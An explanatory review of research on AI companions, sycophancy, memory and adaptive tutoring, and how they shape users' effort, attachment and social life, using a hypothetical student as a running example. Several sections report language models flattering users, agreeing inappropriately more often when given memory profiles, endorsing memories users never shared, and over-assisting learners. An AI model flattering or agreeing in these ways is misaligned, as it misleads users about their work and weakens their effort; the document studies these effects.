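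Employees of an AI company are unusually skilled with AI and have reason to think well of it, and they were guessing what they would have done without it. Still, it makes sense that people attempt more when each attempt takes less work. An engineer who thinks a data dashboard is worth one day's work won't build it if it would take three, but she will if Claude reduces the work to an hour. Her ambitions have grown only to include a project that has become easy, and she may be no more willing to take on a difficult one.

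A few students have raised their career goals after using AI. In interviews for *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025), some said using AI had made them more confident in their abilities and therefore more optimistic about their careers. One became interested in working on the ethics of AI. Others said the course had made little or no difference to their career expectations. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the optimism came from AI and how much from taking a good course.

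The trial by Schimpf and colleagues gives better evidence about the difficulty of people's goals, because it randomly assigned who talked to the AI coach, Leon. The groups did not differ significantly in how difficult people thought their goals were or how committed they felt to them. Leon helped people set goals but did none of the work for them, so the trial does not show whether they would have aimed higher with an assistant that could also do part of the work.

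## Getting used to an AI companion

After a few weeks, Hanna may enjoy her pretend interviews and the companion's compliments less, and the real research post could then become attractive again. But people sometimes keep seeking an experience they no longer enjoy much. If Hanna did that, she could keep spending time with the companion while getting less out of it.

*Habituation* is a weakening response to something that happens repeatedly. Hanna will probably feel less flattered the tenth time the companion calls a draft exceptional than the first. The reference-point model of effort is based on a similar idea.

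### Liking and wanting

Psychologists call the pleasure an experience gives *liking* and the drive to seek it again *wanting*, a distinction that comes from research on addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their 1993 theory in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. They proposed that certain brain systems that use the chemical dopamine make people want drugs and other rewards but do not produce the pleasure. In some people, drugs make these systems oversensitive for a long time, so they want the drug more without liking it more.

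Some of the evidence comes from using drugs or diet to reduce dopamine's effects in people. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, this made them less keen to have more food, cocaine or heroin, but they rated the pleasure as highly as before.

The theory uses "wanting" in a special sense. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that this kind of wanting can be unconscious and need not involve a goal. If Hanna decides over lunch to rehearse an interview that evening, she wants to rehearse in the everyday sense of the word. If she sees the app's icon while revising and opens it before thinking about it, that is closer to what Robinson and Berridge mean.

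How well the theory applies to chatbots is uncertain. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning* treats a split between liking and wanting as unusual, and such a split often involves drugs or other interference with dopamine. People can also have other reasons to keep doing something they enjoy less, such as habit or its continued usefulness.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold AI

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting diverge in people who talk to AI regularly, and reported the results in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and varied how *relationship-seeking* it was. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows an interest in the user as a friend would.

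To do this, they used pairs of replies, one warm and one formal, to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the two styles. This direction is a list of numbers called a steering vector, *v*. They then added a multiple of it while the model was working:

new activity = original activity + λ × v

They used five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model was cold and formal at −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was very warm at 1. They steered the model instead of giving it written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a model out of instructions. In simulated conversations, asking an instructed model to be less friendly largely undid its instructions, while steered models barely changed.

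The main trial involved 2,026 British adults, representative of the population in age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions and to either personal topics or debates about government policy. They also varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations. People talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a comparison study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

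The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Most of the measures are ratings from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold, on average | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +5.4 | Advantage fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change in the difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell with both, faster with the warm AI |
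| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose with both, faster with the warm AI |
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.9 | Fell with the warm AI |

Habituation to the warm AI explains only part of its shrinking advantage in engagement. Ratings of the warm AI fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. So slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold AI more engaging as they got used to it. A drop of 3 points on a 100-point scale suggests that most people were far from bored with the warm AI.

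People liked the model best, and became most attached to it, when λ, which set its warmth, was about 0.5, rather than when it was warmest. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as theirs would be at a λ of 0.27, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the most appealing level.

The researchers called the sadness *separation distress* and used it as their main measure of attachment. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI for good. Some may have been sorry to lose a pleasant, paid routine, as 93% said they had enjoyed taking part. At the end, 44% chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, compared with 28% in the single-session study. This suggests regular contact increased attachment, although the researchers did not randomly assign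 people to the two studies.

Kirk and colleagues found no sign that a month with the warm AI improved emotional or social health more than a month with the cold one. People who discussed personal topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. This may be because the debates helped, since people who debated policy had better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who discussed personal topics had about the same as that group.

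### Sorting people by liking and wanting

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. To find them, Kirk and colleagues estimated each person's trend in liking from daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and their trend in wanting from weekly ratings of sadness that the conversations were over. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

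| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The 23.4% who wanted the AI more while liking it less showed what the researchers called signals of dependency. This pattern was more common with the warm AI than with the cold one, with one extra case for every 20 people, a difference of about 5 percentage points. Rates of 26% with the warm AI and 21% with the cold one would fit the reported results, and would mean that about four-fifths of the cases with the warm AI would have occurred with the cold one too. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal topics with a warm AI and people who debated policy with a cold one, with one extra case for every 12 people.

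The sorting used only the direction of each trend, not its size. Someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while their sadness about losing the AI rose from 10 to 12 would be in the same group as someone for whom both changes were large. The wanting trend also came from a single question that people answered only four times. With so little data, the statistical method pulls each person's trend towards the average, and average sadness was rising. Someone whose sadness did not change would therefore probably count as wanting the AI more.

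Being sad that something has ended is also not quite the same as feeling driven to seek it out. Someone can be sad when a holiday ends without craving another.

For these reasons, the classification is not a diagnosis. To diagnose an addiction, a clinician would ask whether someone had lost control of their use, or continued despite damage to their health, work or relationships. Kirk and colleagues did not test individuals for this, and they described their analysis of individual trends as exploratory. The classification is a reason to look for dependency in longer studies, but it does not mean that a quarter of users are becoming dependent.

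### Whether people keep using a companion

Kirk and colleagues set the number of conversations, so people could not show that they wanted the AI by using it more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) checked whether people kept using a companion chatbot once nobody was paying them. The study randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle.

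Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the participants who had talked to Replika said they had continued at all, compared with 62% of those who had played word games. This is evidence against the idea that companions are unusually habit-forming. But most people who use Replika outside studies chose to download it, often because they wanted company, and they may find it harder to give up than people who tried it because researchers told them to.

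In Guingrich and Graziano's study, Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one week and again after two, people who talked to it reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than people who played word games. By the end of the third week, the difference was no longer significant. The wish could have prompted people to call a friend, or it could mean that the chatbot left them feeling short of company. Guingrich and Graziano asked only what people wanted at that moment, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

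In an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. People liked it less and told it less about themselves over time. Mitsuku was much less capable than current chatbots, so people may have been tiring of its limitations.

### The effort of being understood

Explaining a problem to a friend takes effort. The friend may be busy, misunderstand or disagree. An AI that always takes the user's side removes most of this effort. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues tested how this affects people's view of their friends and family.

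In one experiment, 592 Americans described a personal problem and named someone they would normally ask about it. They then discussed the problem with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking sides. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand them. The effect was small (*d* = 0.18). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic AI would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

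People who had used the sycophantic AI also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Together, the two effects could keep someone from making a call. Suppose Hanna values a talk with her sister about her interview nerves at 5 and rates the effort of explaining herself at 4, so she calls. If the companion has already met part of her need, the talk may be worth only 4 to her, and if it has also raised the effort she expects to 4.5, she won't call.

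In this experiment, the researchers did not check whether people later had the conversation. They came closer to measuring behaviour in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some people had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and others had no assigned AI. Many of the topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so constant agreement from the AI was more likely to matter than in everyday chat.

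By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI (*d* = 0.20). This is equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. The researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

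People with the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one did, and they did not feel significantly less understood by other people. But they now felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The size of the gap between the two statistically explained about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. This is consistent with people comparing their friends to an AI that always understands and finding them less satisfying, though the researchers did not vary the gap directly.

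The results do not show that people put less effort into their relationships. People may have had as many dinners with friends but avoided awkward conversations, which a measure of time would miss. Or they may have put in as much effort as before and enjoyed it a little less. If lower satisfaction eventually reduces effort, three weeks may be too short to see it.

People in this trial showed little sign of getting used to being understood. They felt *more* understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks passed, whereas people in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood by theirs. This may be because a sycophantic AI responds to whatever new problem the user brings, while a friendly manner soon becomes familiar. The trials also differed in the models and questions they used, so the contrast may have nothing to do with sycophancy.

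In another of their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to all three kinds of AI, unlabeled, for three exchanges each, and then choose which one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. These were first impressions, and a later choice might be less lopsided, since a warm AI's early advantage shrank by more than half within a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

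### Turning to other people

Going without AI might lead people to make more effort to see others. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT every day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

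People who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than those who didn't, and met more people in person. The difference in time spent socialising grew during the two weeks. Asking someone for help takes initiative, and an assistant makes asking unnecessary. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of those who had gone without AI mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues.

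This doesn't necessarily conflict with the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people using the sycophantic AI and people using the neutral one spent equal time with others. That trial compared two styles of AI, while Zhao and colleagues took AI away altogether. An assistant could replace a conversation with a colleague whether or not it flatters the user.

Two weeks after the AI ban ended, people who had followed the two-week ban also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than those who had followed the one-day ban (0.18 standard deviations each). They might have learned that they could manage without AI. However, neither difference was significant when the ban ended, and almost 30% of participants did not answer the later survey. People also received $80 for complying with the two-week ban but under $6 for the one-day ban, which may have made the longer ban feel more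 worthwhile.

Studies that follow people who chose to use companions are longer but provide weaker evidence of cause. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. The researchers measured time with others only at the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen because of the chatbots or had been low all along.

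Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research that compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. Their language showed more signs of loneliness and depression than that of similar users. Talayeh Aledavood, a researcher on the study, says that a companion "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships" and that people eventually stop reaching out. Reddit posts cannot show directly whether people stopped calling their friends, and many of the 18 users interviewed had turned to a companion after a bereavement or breakup. Some had used it to practise a difficult conversation, for example with a supervisor, which could make them more likely to have the real one.

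### Encouragement to exercise

A six-month trial of AI exercise partners is more direct evidence about effort because it counted steps. Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) recruited 280 students in Switzerland for *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* and set them a goal of 10,000 steps a day. For three months, some exercised alone, some had another student as a partner, and some had an AI partner called Alex, which sent encouraging messages and reported made-up step counts of its own. The app then removed the partners and kept counting steps for three more months.

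Students felt a much stronger bond with Alex (about 4 to 4.5 out of 7) than with a human partner (about 2.6), who often didn't reply. But students with Alex did not walk more than those who exercised alone. Steps fell in all the groups during the first three months, which included winter holidays and exams, and the drop from their starting level was somewhat larger for students with Alex than for those on their own. Students with a human partner walked significantly more than those with a cyborg-like Alex, but not significantly more than those with a human-looking one.

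One reason may be that Alex's efforts were imaginary. "There isn't a person walking in front of me," one student said. A human partner who had walked 12,000 steps on a wet November weekday had shown that it was possible. The results are uncertain because only 128 students provided steps for the full six months and the trial was too small to detect modest effects. Still, they give reason not to assume that people who feel supported by a companion will work harder.

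The career coach Leon seemed to help people in the trial by Schimpf and colleagues, but they talked to it only once, so they had no time to get used to it. A coach's fortieth reminder may have less effect than a new question.

### From companionship to work and study

Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues measured work, study or persistence, so their trials cannot show whether a month with a warm or flattering companion would lead Hanna to spend less time on statistics or give up sooner on a hard problem.

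Their findings would imply this only if several other things were also true. If the companion reduces her studying by taking up time, she must use it for much longer than the 5 to 10 minutes a day in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and that time must replace studying rather than television. If it reduces her studying by changing her expectations, getting used to an AI that understands her easily must also make her less patient with difficult mathematics. But people may well keep separate standards for friends and for homework.

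To test for such effects, researchers could randomly assign students to a warm companion, a plain assistant or neither for a term, and let them use it as much as they liked. They would need to record how long students used it and how long they studied, and give them difficult problems to do alone at the start, middle and end. The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, each group needs roughly

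n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. If the effect on persistence were as small as the effect on social satisfaction, with a *d* of 0.2, that would be about 390 students per group, plus enough extra to replace those who drop out.

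## When the system adapts to its user

Hanna's companion has changed since the start of term. It mentions the research post without a reminder, it has become warmer since she began giving its cheerful replies a thumbs-up, and its interview questions are getting harder. These are forms of *personal adaptation*, in which a system changes its behaviour to fit one user. In most experiments on praise, ready answers and warmth, everyone in a group used a system that behaved the same way. An adaptive system could reduce Hanna's effort more than those systems would if it learns exactly which compliments she likes, or increase it if it learns what she can almost do.

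### Remembering, pleasing and fitting the task

A companion with memory stores facts about its user, usually without changing the language model itself. A separate program, often another language model, goes through past conversations and writes down what seems worth keeping. The system then puts some of this text before the user's next message. In the four-week trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation and then each week's. The summaries covered facts about the person, their preferences and emotions, any advice the AI had given, and what the AI had claimed about itself, such as a name. Other systems keep many separate notes and retrieve the ones closest in meaning to the new message.

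A system can also learn which replies a user prefers. Developers could fit a separate set of rewards to each user's choices, instead of one set to the choices of many raters. If Hanna chose a flattering reply over a frank one 90 times in 100, the flattering reply's reward would be about 2.2 higher, compared with 0.41 higher for raters who chose it 60 times in 100. A system trained on her choices would therefore flatter her much more than one trained on theirs.

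Not everyone prefers agreement, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies that people chose and rejected in three large datasets. People chose the more agreeable reply more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, and it was also stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A system that learns from each user might therefore give some people more flattery and others more honesty.

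A user may also get flattery without asking for it. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steered model, its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Even if Hanna rewards only warmth, she may end up with a more sycophantic companion.

Tutoring systems can adjust the difficulty of a task, or the amount of help, to the user's skill, which they have to infer from what the user does. Suppose a tutoring system starts by estimating a 50% chance that Hanna understands confidence intervals. If she does, she has a 60% chance of solving a problem at the first attempt, and if she doesn't, 20%. If she solves it, the estimate rises to 75% (0.6/0.8), and the system offers something harder. If she fails, it drops to 33% (0.4/1.2), and the system offers something easier. Real systems consider many levels of skill and use more clues, such as how long she took.

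### How the objective decides the result

Suppose the companion can respond to Hanna's draft with praise or with a challenge, such as rewriting the opening around one piece of experience. In this example, all the numbers are invented. She rates the praise at 8 out of 10, but it lowers her effort the following week by 1 point. She rates the challenge at 6, and it raises her effort by 1. A system that maximises ratings will learn to praise her. Its developers could instead have it maximise

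score = rating + w × change in effort,

where *w* is how many rating points they would give up for one point of effort. Praise then scores 8 − w and the challenge scores 6 + w, so the system chooses the challenge once *w* is greater than 1.

| w | Praise | Challenge | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | Praise |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | Praise |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | Challenge |

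The result could change as Hanna gets used to praise. If her rating of praise falls to 6.5, the system will choose the challenge once *w* exceeds 0.25. Kirk and colleagues argue that developers usually collect preferences after single conversations, and that these preferences overstate how much people will like a warm AI in the long run. Ratings from the tenth week might lead to a less flattering system than ratings from the first day, even if nobody measured effort.

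The result also depends on the person. Suppose a classmate is close to giving up, so praise raises his effort by 1 and a challenge lowers it by 1. Praise then scores 8 + w and the challenge 6 − w, so the system should praise him whatever the value of *w*. A single rule for everyone would be wrong for either Hanna or her classmate, which is a good argument for adaptation.

The system would be slow to learn this difference, though. Ratings arrive within seconds, but effort takes a week to observe and also depends on deadlines, illness and the weather. If Hanna's effort varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 4 points, the 2-point difference between praise and a challenge is an effect size (*d*) of 0.5. By the usual formula for sample size, the system would need about 63 weeks of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so it would have to learn mostly from other people who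 resemble her.

Developers might therefore use something easier to measure, such as how often people come back, but Hanna could keep coming back for years without learning any statistics. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) designed a system that estimates how well someone would do alone, then weighs the benefit of helping against the risk that too much help will make them ignore the AI or switch it off. In simulations, this worked better than always helping or never helping. The system plans ahead and sometimes withholds help so that people stay receptive to its advice. Liu and colleagues instead want developers to optimise for what people can do in the long term.

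### Memory and inappropriate agreement

There is good evidence that information about a user can make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues created 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Fourteen models answered them with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

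The effect was weaker in long conversations. When about 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) of unrelated science and mathematics text came between the profile and the message, the rate was 2.4 points higher than with no profile or conversation. When the text in between was the user's own conversation, the rate was 3.5 points higher. But starting a new chat would usually bring the profile close to the message again.

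How a user writes may matter more than the profile a system keeps of them. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from writers who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from writers who seemed open to it. That 20-point gap is almost three times the average effect of a profile, so Hanna may be able to undo much of her profile's effect by making clear that she wants criticism.

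A test with invented users is controlled, but it doesn't show what happens with real ones. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. The models answered with no background, a student's full conversation history, or a memory profile made from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

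| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

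A model can have information about a user without becoming noticeably more sycophantic, as was the case with GPT 5.1. In three of the other models, short profiles had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the full conversations they came from. This may be because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which a model could take to mean siding with the user. If so, better instructions might solve much of the problem.

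Adding unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long unrelated conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so the effect of length alone probably depends on the model and the test. Jain and colleagues built their own profiles because they could not test the memory features in commercial chatbots directly.

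Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, suggest another way memory can distort replies. They tested six models with four memory systems on 1,700 questions, scoring how well they avoided irrelevant personal details, repetition and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%. On questions containing false claims related to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting sycophancy fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it.

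The memory systems often retrieved notes irrelevant to the question, and the models gave these notes more than twice as much weight as the question itself, even after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the notes helped only partly and often made the models worse at using relevant notes.

Hu and colleagues also asked the models about invented memories, meaning things the user had never told them. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 68 without memory to between 22 and 27 with memory. This kind of error could affect effort. If Hanna wrongly believes she finished the second page last week and her companion agrees, she could go on thinking she is closer to her goal than she is.

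### How people respond to being remembered

Kirk and colleagues tested how an AI's memory affects users by turning it on for a random half of the people in their month-long trial. In that half, 84% thought the AI remembered them, compared with 33% in the other half. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI, or on their emotional or social health.

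Memory did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. It also made AI assistants in general seem more conscious, by 4.5 points. A warm manner made the AI seem much more like a friend, by 14.5 points, and made people more likely to think it remembered them even when it did not. The researchers suggest that this illusion may partly explain why real memory added so little.

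Another possible reason is that people picked a topic from a list for each short conversation, so the AI may have had few chances to make good use of what it remembered. Memory could matter more to someone who works on the same application for six weeks. The trial doesn't show whether memory would make that person work more or less, because it measured no effort outside the conversations.

### Why a more agreeable AI may not reduce effort

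None of the three studies of memory and sycophancy measured how hard people tried afterwards. Memory would reduce Hanna's effort in this way only if it made the companion agree with her more, the extra agreement changed what she believed about her work, and the new belief led her to do less.

The extra agreement may be small. If Hanna asks for a judgement on her work 20 times a month, an increase of 7 percentage points means one or two more undeserved endorsements. The increase found for Gemini 2.5 Pro would mean nine more, but that increase was measured in personal conflicts and may not apply to drafts. She may also learn to discount the praise, or, if she believes it, she might set herself a harder goal.

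Memory can also make feedback more accurate. SyPr, the measure of excessive praise, depends on the quality expected from a particular person, which a system can judge better if it has that person's earlier drafts. It could then correctly tell Hanna that her new opening is clearer than last month's. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that a model giving advice can take account of how people see themselves and still offer constructive guidance.

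Memory may therefore both increase flattery and improve feedback. To find out which matters more for effort, researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant with or without memory and count how many times each person revises a long piece of work. To separate the effect of memory from the effect of agreement, they would need to include both models that become more sycophantic with memory and models that, like GPT 5.1, do not.

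### Help chosen for later learning

Some researchers have built systems that aim to improve what people can do later. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave people short descriptions of invented characters and asked which exercises would suit them. For each question, a system chose one of four kinds of help: none, an explanation without an answer, an answer with an explanation, or the same answer and explanation only if the person asked. It learned from 142 earlier participants who had received the different kinds of help largely at random. Its reward was

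(1 − λ) × p + λ × d,

where *p* is accuracy on the current question, *d* is accuracy on later questions without help, and λ sets the balance between them. This has the same form as the example of praise and challenge, with *w* equal to λ/(1 − λ). One version of the system aimed only for immediate accuracy (λ = 0) and another only for learning (λ = 1).

In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version designed to improve accuracy consistently did so. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking hard answered 75% of the questions correctly with it, compared with 59% for people working alone and 71% for the AI alone.

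The version that aimed for learning was less successful. It taught people more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among those who were less inclined to think hard. Even for them, it was no better than always giving an answer with an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues blame this partly on a weak signal, because each person in the first experiment answered only six questions in the final test. The system also had no kind of help to choose from that reliably made people learn.

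More recent work has had some success with physical skills. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, used AI to help people learn to drive in a simulator. Their system looks for situations where the driver has the most to learn, which they estimate as

learnability = expected score with help − expected score alone.

Learnability is close to zero when the driver can already manage alone or when the situation is too hard for help to make a difference. The system scores each possible course of action by a weighted sum of its average learnability and how well it completes the task, then steers the driver towards the best one.

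In a racing task, people practised for two laps and then drove alone. Those who had practised with the system improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as people whose steering the computer had blended with an expert's. In a parking task, the system's users improved more than seven times as much when starting from an unfamiliar angle. Such ratios can be large just because the comparison group barely improved, and each group had only ten people. People who practised racing without any help improved their lap times even more, although they crashed more than twice as often during practice.

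The system also estimated learnability from other beginners and did not update its estimates as each driver improved. The experiments therefore support choosing help with learning in mind more than they support adapting that help to individuals. They measured skill, not whether people kept trying.

### Problems fitted to the learner

The best trial of personal adaptation took place in ten high schools in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students on a five-month Python course to get either practice problems in a fixed sequence, from easy to hard in each part of the course, or problems that an algorithm chose for them. Everyone had the same lessons and chatbot, which had instructions not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort.

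The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and the highest level they could reach with practice. It updated these estimates after each problem, using a language model to judge how many serious attempts the student had made and whether they had asked the chatbot for explanations or just for the answer. It then simulated many sequences of problems and gave the student the first problem from the best one.

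Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those who had received adapted problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. This contrasts with the finding that weaker students often ask for help too much when they control it themselves.

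Students in the trial who got adapted problems solved about as many as the others, but spent more time and made more attempts. These differences statistically accounted for nearly all of their gain in the exam. Both groups had the same chatbot, but the students with adapted problems used it more productively, for example by asking for explanations. Perhaps students have less reason to ask for the answer when a problem is just within reach. If so, developers could reduce requests for answers by changing the problems rather than the assistant.

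But the students may have spent more time and made more attempts because they had to, rather than because they had become more persistent. The algorithm gave them harder problems on average, and they had to solve each one before moving on. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone does not explain the better exam results, but their evidence comes from a pilot analysis of only 28 students. Encouragingly, the students coped with harder problems without dropping out more. About 26% of those with adapted problems and 27% of the others were missing from the main analysis, because they had left, missed the exam or been excluded.

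The groups may also have differed in motivation. In a survey near the start of the course, 44% of students with adapted problems said they were mainly there to learn useful skills, compared with 32% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, since the researchers compared many characteristics. The exam result was almost the same after they adjusted for motivation and other differences. The students also had a strong incentive to continue, because the course led to a certificate they could use in college applications. Someone learning Python alone, without that incentive, might give up when given a harder problem.

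Beginners may have the most to gain from well-chosen problems because early habits can reinforce themselves. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled people who rely on AI more whenever it seems to do better than they do. In the model, skill grows with practice and fades when people hand work over. Skill always settles at the same level if reliance is fixed, but if reliance changes with results, there are two possible outcomes, and a small difference in starting skill or reliance can determine which one occurs. Someone who starts slightly weaker may rely on AI more, practise less and end up less skilled than they would have been without it. A tutor that gives beginners problems they can solve might prevent this, although the model is purely mathematical and does not test such a tutor.

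### Trials of adaptation and persistence

A few smaller studies have compared adapted and unadapted systems on measures closer to motivation. In *Development and Evaluation of Adaptive Learning Support System* (2025), students given programming exercises matched to their skill submitted more correct programs and completed more concepts than students given random ones. The paper suggests that matching may have increased their motivation, but they could have completed more just because the exercises suited them better.

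In *Adaptive Gen-AI Guidance in Virtual Reality* (2024), people learned to make pizza in a simulated kitchen. Those with adaptive guidance stayed longer than those with fixed guidance. This may mean they were more engaged, but some of the extra time could have come from waiting for the AI to respond. The paper concludes that moderate adaptation worked best, because too much could leave learners with less to decide and explore for themselves.

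*SocialCoach* (2026) tested whether it helps to keep adapting a plan after the start. Ten people each received a personal plan of ten sessions for practising social skills, and for five of them the system revised the plan after every session. Those five rated the sessions as more engaging on average than the other five did, but in such small groups one or two enthusiasts could produce that result.

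None of these studies tested whether people keep going with a hard task once the adaptive system is gone. Always getting problems of the right difficulty might teach people that effort usually leads to success, which should make them more persistent. Or it might leave them less prepared for problems that haven't been matched to their ability. To test this, researchers could give some students adapted problems and others fixed problems for a term. All the students would then work alone on the same mix of easy, hard and nearly impossible problems, while the researchers recorded how long they tried each one before moving on.

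## Designing help and rewards that keep people trying

Even if an adaptive tutor gives Hanna problems just within her reach, she will sometimes get stuck. She may give up in frustration if the tutor helps too little, but if it helps too much, she will finish the problem without getting the practice and may lose interest in working things out for herself. Education researchers call this the *assistance dilemma*.

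A common response is *scaffolding*, in which a tutor gives partial help, such as hints, and reduces it as the learner needs it less. Suppose Hanna can't work out a confidence interval. The assistant could ask her what she needs to estimate. If that isn't enough, it could name the formula, then work the first step, and show the full solution only as a last resort. By the end of term, it might offer only the opening question. Designers can also make people attempt a problem before they get help, delay the help, or limit the amount.

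People who got hints did better than people who got answers in the fraction experiments and in the Turkish trial of a guarded tutor, but neither study tested the effect of hints alone.

### How readily models help

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, measured when language models help and how much they give away. A small model played a student working through 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers, and four more capable models acted as teachers. Each teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could either wait or interrupt with a message, but it could interrupt only once.

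The teachers interrupted 90% of the time, after seeing an average of 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary led to similar results.

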